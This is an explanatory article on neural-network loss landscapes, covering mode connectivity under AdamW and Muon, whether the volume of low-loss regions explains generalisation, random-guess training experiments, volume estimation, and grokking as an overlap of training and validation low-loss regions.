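The choice of optimiser also affects where a run ends. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* compares AdamW with Muon, a newer optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Earlier theory shows that if AdamW converges with weight decay of strength λ, no single weight can be larger than 1/λ. For Muon, the same limit applies to each matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions.

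For each optimiser, the paper studies the set of solutions that fit the training data perfectly and satisfy the optimiser's limit. It proves that this set is connected for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if that layer is wide enough. The earlier theorems do not imply this, because their paths may pass through weights that break the limit.

The Muon proof counts activation patterns, which are the subsets of training examples that a ReLU neuron can respond to. Neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight can merge without breaking the limit. If the layer has at least four times as many neurons as there are patterns, merging leaves at least half the neurons idle, which makes room to move from one solution to another. With 100 examples and two inputs there are about 200 patterns, so about 800 neurons are enough. For CIFAR-10 images the number of patterns is astronomically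 large. The threshold for AdamW is different and depends only on the data and the weight decay.

The theorem doesn't show that training could follow such a path, or even reach every solution on it. In a wide network, the sets of solutions that the two optimisers reach may or may not overlap, depending on the data and the strength of weight decay.

In a narrow network, a loss barrier can separate them. The paper's example has two hidden neurons and training inputs that come in opposite pairs. A simplified version has four inputs, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the correct output is always 1. If both output weights are 1, there are two quite different perfect fits:

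- **Solution A** has incoming weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1). It computes |x₁ + x₂|, where x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs.
- **Solution B** has incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). It computes |x₁ − x₂|.

On the new input (1, 1), solution A outputs 2 and solution B outputs 0. Any path from A to B must change the sign of one of the first neuron's incoming weights, even if the neurons swap places. Suppose it is the second weight. When that weight is zero, the first neuron outputs 0 for both (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the second neuron can respond to at most one of them. The network therefore outputs 0 instead of 1 on at least one of these inputs, so the loss, defined as half the squared error, is at least ½.

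Neither optimiser's limit favours A or B here because the example is too symmetric. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* proves that for some less symmetric inputs, AdamW's limit selects one piece of the solution set and Muon's selects another. Solutions from the same optimiser can then be connected by a path of zero loss, after reordering neurons if necessary, but every path between an AdamW solution and a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least ½.

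The language-model experiments show no such separation. They use versions of GPT-2 with about 30 million weights, trained from different seeds. The table gives the average barriers in validation loss between aligned models trained with the same optimiser, along the straight line and along a path with one trainable bend.

| Text collection | AdamW, straight | AdamW, bent | Muon, straight | Muon, bent |
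|---|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Stories | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| BookCorpus | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| One Billion Word | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A barrier of 0.05 raises perplexity by about 5%, and one of 0.45 raises it by 57%.

Bent paths also joined AdamW models to Muon models at low loss, and the stable rank of the weight matrices changed along these paths. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Four singular values of 2 give a stable rank of 4, while the values 4, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2. AdamW's matrices tend to have a few singular values much larger than the rest. In one layer of a larger GPT-2 model, with about 50 million weights, the stable rank rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end, while validation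 loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. On paths between two models from the same optimiser, the stable rank hardly changed. Yunis also proposes that the way singular values evolve during training explains mode connectivity.

The networks between an AdamW model and a Muon model also did relatively well on unfamiliar text. Along a path trained on enwik8, which comes from Wikipedia, the loss on a collection of stories was lower than the average of the two end models' losses, weighted by position on the path. Other pairs of training and test collections gave similar results. Beating this average is easier than beating the better end model, and choosing the best point on the path requires some of the unfamiliar text.

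## Does the volume of a low-loss region decide which solution training finds?

Networks that fit their training data perfectly and fail on new data are easy to make. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, trained a ResNet-18 on photographs of house numbers with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The network classified every training image correctly but only 28.2% of the test images. Trained from the same starting weights without the extra term, it scored 97.1%. Ordinary training doesn't find solutions that score 28%, though they fit the training data equally well.

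According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that generalise take up far more of weight space than solutions that don't, so almost any method of reaching a low training loss will end at one that generalises. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) gives an early version, attributing the gap between good and terrible networks to the size of a solution's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which training reaches it. On this view, the choice of optimiser explains only the small differences among good networks.

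### Why the number of dimensions matters

If one region is 10% narrower than another in a single direction, it has 90% of the other's volume. If it is 10% narrower in each of 1,000 directions, it has 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, of the other's volume. Real networks have far more than 1,000 weights, so two solutions that look almost equally wide in a plot can differ enormously in volume.

Huang and colleagues estimated the volume of the region around a solution where the loss stays below 0.1. They moved away from the solution in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss reached 0.1 in each. If n is the number of weights and ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, then

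volume = ωₙ × average of rⁿ

On the house-number data, the regions around good solutions had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than those around poisoned ones. A small difference in width can produce a ratio this large. In a network with 270,000 weights, about the size of the ResNet-18 described in the paper, a region 9% wider in every direction has over 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume.

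If volume matters more than the optimiser, very different optimisers should all find networks that generalise. Huang and colleagues trained a VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which were not gradient methods. All 13 produced networks that did far better on the test set than a linear model, which scored 49% despite also fitting the training data perfectly.

They also made a problem on which networks should fail if the hypothesis is right. Two classes of points lay in rings, and a circle between the inner rings separated them. When the gap between the rings was wide, networks found the circle. When the gap was very narrow, the circle passed so close to the points that tiny changes to the weights would misclassify them, so the low-loss region around that solution was small. Networks then drew irregular boundaries around individual points.

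### How volume differs from curvature

Suppose the loss around a solution is a quadratic bowl with Hessian eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. The region where the loss rises by less than c is an ellipsoid with radii √(2c/λᵢ), so its volume is proportional to 1/√(λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ). The volume therefore depends on every eigenvalue, whereas the trace mostly reflects the large ones and sharpness measured by the largest eigenvalue leaves out all the others.

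Suppose one bowl in 1,000 dimensions has curvature 100 in a single direction and 1 in the other 999, while another has curvature 2 in every direction. The first is 50 times sharper as measured by the largest eigenvalue, but its volume is about 10¹⁴⁹ times larger.

The formula breaks down when an eigenvalue is zero, since it then gives an infinite volume, and trained networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such models by studying how fast the volume shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Let V(c) be the volume of the weight settings near a solution whose loss is within c of the solution's. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give the rule for small c, which holds apart from a possible logarithmic factor:

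V(c) ≈ constant × c^λ

Here λ, no longer an eigenvalue, is the local learning coefficient. It equals n/2 when the Hessian has no zero eigenvalues and is lower when some directions are flatter than a quadratic bowl. Three losses with two weights, x and y, show how this works around the solution (0, 0):

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Local learning coefficient | Area left when the threshold falls 100-fold |
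|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1/100 |
| x² + y⁴ | 2 and 0 | ¾ | about 1/32 |
| x² | 2 and 0 | ½ | 1/10 |

At the origin, x² + y⁴ and x² have the same Hessian but different coefficients. The loss of the two-weight network f(x) = abx behaves like x² near its solution curve. With both weights limited to 10, the low-loss strip around each branch of that curve shrinks to a tenth of its area when the loss threshold falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

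The coefficient also avoids the rescaling objection. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates stretches small volumes by a limited factor, which changes the constant in the formula but not the exponent. The exponent determines which of two solutions keeps more volume as the threshold approaches zero, but the constants can matter more at the loss where training stops. The coefficient is still a local measure, and *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, warns that generalisation is "not just a question of broad basins".

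### Finding networks by guessing

The most direct test of the hypothesis finds solutions without using gradients. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used a method they call guess and check. They drew every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network classified all the training examples correctly. The chance of finding a solution in any region of that weight range is therefore proportional to the volume of solutions there.

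Guessing weights at random until a network fits its training data is practical only for tiny problems. Tossing a coin for each label gets 16 two-class examples right about once in 65,536 tries, and 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues used 2 to 32 training images from two classes and a LeNet with over 10,000 weights. Some settings of those weights fit the training images but got all 10,000 test images wrong. Yet the networks they found by guessing did about as well on new images as those trained by SGD.

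The match held only between networks with similar training loss, measured after normalising the weights. Without that restriction, SGD did much better, because most of the guessed networks had a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the similar test accuracy of SGD and guess and check to poor starting weights for SGD. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 give large class scores, so the loss and its gradient almost vanish once the network gets the training examples right, and SGD stops improving. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. From those starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. From standard starting weights, whose scale depends on the size of each layer, SGD averaged 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't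 change a ReLU network's decisions.

A typical solution, by volume, generalises far better than chance, but SGD finds solutions that make about a fifth as many mistakes. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. SGD still improved their test accuracy in almost every case. The best solutions must therefore occupy only a small part of the set of solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that volume alone explains good generalisation.

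Peleg and Hein stopped some well-initialised SGD runs after one pass through the data, when their normalised losses were similar to those of the guessed networks, and the SGD networks still did better. This is evidence against the view that volume decides the outcome at each level of loss and that SGD does better only because it reaches a lower loss.

Their experiments also separate the effects of width and depth:

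- **Width.** Wider networks trained by SGD generalised better. Guessed networks did about the same at every width, and the chance of a random network fitting the data stayed constant. The benefit of width therefore comes from SGD.
- **Depth.** Guessed networks got worse as layers were added, and SGD networks got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture.

Chiang and colleagues reported that, at equal loss, guessed networks improve with width. Peleg and Hein reproduced this result with the same normalisation, which divides the output by the size of each layer's weights. When they instead divided by how fast the output can change with the input, guessed networks got worse with width.

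Both studies are very small, and Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth always hurts. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* studies matrix factorisation, a simpler model that represents a matrix as a product of trainable matrices. It proves that guess and check gets worse with width but better with depth. The width result, at least, also suggests that wide networks need something beyond volume to generalise.

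### How likely is a trained network?

For larger networks, researchers have to estimate volumes instead of guessing weights. Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume of the region around a trained network where predictions stay almost the same, weighted by the distribution of starting weights. This weighted volume is the chance that randomly drawn starting weights fall in that region. For Pythia 31M, a small open language model, they estimate this chance at 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

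The volume hypothesis has several versions that make different predictions. Under the strongest, training draws solutions from the Bayesian posterior, so the probability of a weight setting depends only on its loss and its probability under the starting distribution. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks, and Peleg and Hein's results are also evidence against it. A weaker version covers only which low-loss region training ends in. The chance of ending in a region is proportional to the size of the area from which training flows into it, but SGD may still favor some solutions within that region over others.

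The volume of a low-loss region is hard to estimate. Averaging rⁿ over random directions, where r is the distance to the region's boundary and n is the number of dimensions, is correct in principle. But a few rare, very long directions provide almost all of the volume, and a sample will usually miss them. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions is an ellipsoid with radius 1 along half of its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume is 10⁵⁰⁰ times that of a ball of radius 1, but the boundary is only about 1.41 away in a typical random direction, which gives an estimate of about 10¹⁴⁸ times. For networks with millions of weights, Scherlis and Belrose report that this method's estimates are usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude.

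Their improved method samples flat directions more often, then corrects for this oversampling. It finds these directions with little extra compute by using the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimiser already keeps. The new estimates are higher, and therefore more accurate, because this kind of estimate very rarely overshoots by much. Nobody knows how far below the true volume they still are.

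With this method, a poisoned image classifier with 3.4 million weights had a smaller volume than a normal one. For much of training, though, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when its validation loss also became much worse.

Scherlis and Belrose found that volume shrank with the threshold c roughly as c^(n/2), as it would around an ordinary quadratic bowl. Studies of the local learning coefficient find lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect the difference arises because they measure changes in predictions instead of training loss, or because their weighting cuts off the flat directions.

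Small volumes for poisoned networks fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that SGD's probability of finding a solution is proportional to its volume. A direct test, which Scherlis and Belrose propose as future work, would measure what share of starting weights leads to each final behaviour.

### More data, smaller regions

Poisoned networks are an extreme comparison. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compares ordinary solutions with better ones obtained by training on more data. A network trained on all 60,000 images in a set of handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is also a solution in the 60-image landscape, but training on the 60 images alone never finds it.

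In that small landscape, the network trained on 60 images had a much larger volume than the one trained on 60,000, but its test accuracy was 67.5%, against 97.7%. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where test accuracy was 19.7% after training on 0.1% of the images and 52.8% after training on all of them. The volume hypothesis usually holds both that training finds large-volume solutions and that these generalise better. Here training did end at the solution with the largest volume of those compared, but that solution did not generalise best.

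As the training set grew, the volume of the solution that training found almost always shrank. For image classifiers, the largest distance to the edge of the region followed a power law over three orders of magnitude:

largest radius ∝ D^α

Here D is the number of training examples. For a small fully connected network on handwritten digits, α was −0.18, so a thousand times more data cut the radius to about 28%. That network has about 235,000 weights, so the volume of the low-loss region fell by roughly 129,000 orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, α was −0.34 for a fully connected network and −0.23 for a convolutional one. The convolutional network also generalised better.

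The solutions from small datasets shrink even faster. Once the landscape includes images they were not trained on, their loss usually rises above the threshold and they stop being solutions. A solution that came from a larger dataset and was comparatively small before is then the largest one left.

Small volumes are not good in general, however. Adding about 3% of wrongly labelled examples shrank the volume noticeably, and by more than the same number of correct ones did. With the dataset held fixed, SAM and smaller batches both gave larger volumes and better test accuracy, as the flatness account predicts. Like sharpness, volume tracks generalisation within one training set but can rank solutions wrongly across training sets.

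The claim about training also had exceptions on a two-class spiral and on modular arithmetic, where the region that training found with the larger datasets was sometimes smaller than regions found with even more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions with similar test accuracy could together take up more volume than a few large ones. This is possible, but they did not count the regions, and without a count almost any measurement would be consistent with the hypothesis.

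Their estimates also use the plain average over random directions, without Scherlis and Belrose's correction. They found the same trends with 50 directions as with 500, but both samples could miss the same rare long directions. Raw volume also depends on how the weights are scaled. Doubling the first layer's weights in the digit network and halving the second layer's leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the volume around it by about 10⁵⁰⁶⁰⁰, because the first layer has many more weights. Fan and colleagues reduce this problem with filter normalisation.

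### Grokking as an overlap between two regions

Fan and colleagues also measured volume during grokking, the delayed jump in test accuracy after a network has memorised its training data. In a small network learning modular arithmetic, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy first stayed flat and then rose. Training reached a large region of solutions that memorise and later moved to a smaller region of solutions that generalise, so volume may help to explain which solution training finds first, but not which one it ends with.

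*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, by the group that developed Low-Loss Path Finding, attributes the delay between memorisation and generalisation to a mismatch between the regions of low training loss and low validation loss. A grokking run enters the region of low training loss early but reaches its overlap with the region of low validation loss much later. The weights keep moving after training accuracy reaches 100% because the cross-entropy loss is still above zero. In one run, the training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002 between memorisation and generalisation.

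Part of this is true by definition, since any network that fits the training data but not the validation data is inside the region of low training loss and outside the region of low validation loss. The interesting claims are that the data and the architecture determine how much the two regions overlap, and that optimiser settings cannot produce grokking when the overlap is large.

To test the framework, Tian and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 possible sums for training. They varied how the data was split while keeping the model, optimiser and training-set size the same. A random split often puts one of a + b and b + a in the training set and the other in the validation set. When the researchers always kept both in the same set, none of ten runs with different seeds and splits grokked. Training accuracy still reached 100%, but validation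 accuracy stayed low throughout.

The result shows that training set size doesn't determine whether a network groks. It also weakens the case for two proposed signs of grokking, since spikes in the training loss and a partial concentration of the network's weights on a few frequencies appeared in these runs too.

But the new split also changes how much the network can learn from its examples. Addition doesn't depend on order, so a training set with both (a, b) and (b, a) carries less information than one with two unrelated sums. Tian and colleagues measure this by coverage, the share of unordered pairs for which at least one order is in the training set.

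| Split | Coverage | Grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 50% for training | 0.747 | Yes |
| Random, 45% for training | 0.695 | Yes |
| Random, 40% for training | 0.637 | No |
| Half for training, 60% of mirror pairs kept together | 0.680 | Yes |
| Half for training, 70% of mirror pairs kept together | 0.648 | No |
| Half for training, all mirror pairs kept together | 0.500 | No |

Grokking stops at about the same coverage whether the researchers remove examples or keep mirror pairs together, so a shortage of distinct examples would explain the result without reference to the shape of the regions. Keeping mirror pairs together also makes validation harder, because a network can no longer answer validation sums by memorising their mirror images and ignoring order. In a random split, it can answer about half of them that way.

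The two accounts are compatible. The set of networks with low loss on all 9,409 sums is the same for every split. But the number of other networks that fit the training half can change, and it is probably larger when that half is less informative. Tian and colleagues did not measure this, because nobody can compute the volumes of such regions. They used indirect evidence. For example, as the dataset grew, the number of combinations of learning rate and weight decay that led to memorisation fell to zero, which fits a growing overlap. They also trained networks to fit one half of the data and fail on the other. This became harder with more data, but on the largest dataset the networks could hardly fit even the half they were meant to fit, so the test may have measured general difficulty in training.

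This picture also requires the low-loss region for the full set of sums to be connected. Tian and colleagues conjecture that it is, based on low-loss paths between ten pairs of networks, but those paths cannot prove it. Even if the conjecture is true, the larger region for the training half need not be connected. For the training half alone, they report one path, on a different task (x to the power of y). Modular arithmetic is also unlike most other data because it has no noise and has an exact symmetry.

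### What the training landscape cannot determine

A two-weight example shows why the overlap matters even when the training landscape is fully known. The network f(x₁, x₂) = ax₁ + bx₂ trains on one example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. Its loss is (a + b − 2)², so its solutions form the line a + b = 2. Suppose the test input is (1, 0).

If the true rule is x₁ + x₂, the correct test answer is 1, and of the two solutions only (1, 1) is right. If the true rule is 2x₁, the correct answer is 2, and only (2, 0) is right. The training example is the same under both rules, so the sharpness, volume and connectivity of the solutions are also the same. Only the test landscape changes, so its low-loss region crosses the training valley at a different point.

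This is consistent with PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold only with high probability over training sets drawn from the same source as the test examples. If half of the examples from a source are (1, 1) and half are (1, 0), about one in a thousand training sets of ten examples will contain no (1, 0).

Volume can therefore predict generalisation only if the functions that fill most of the region of low training loss also suit the task. For images of digits and house numbers they mostly do, at least compared with poisoned alternatives. For the narrow rings they did not, and no measurement around the solutions that training found would have revealed the missing circle. More training data removes weight settings that fit the old examples but fail on the new ones, which brings the region of low training loss closer to the region of low test loss, whatever the volumes were before.
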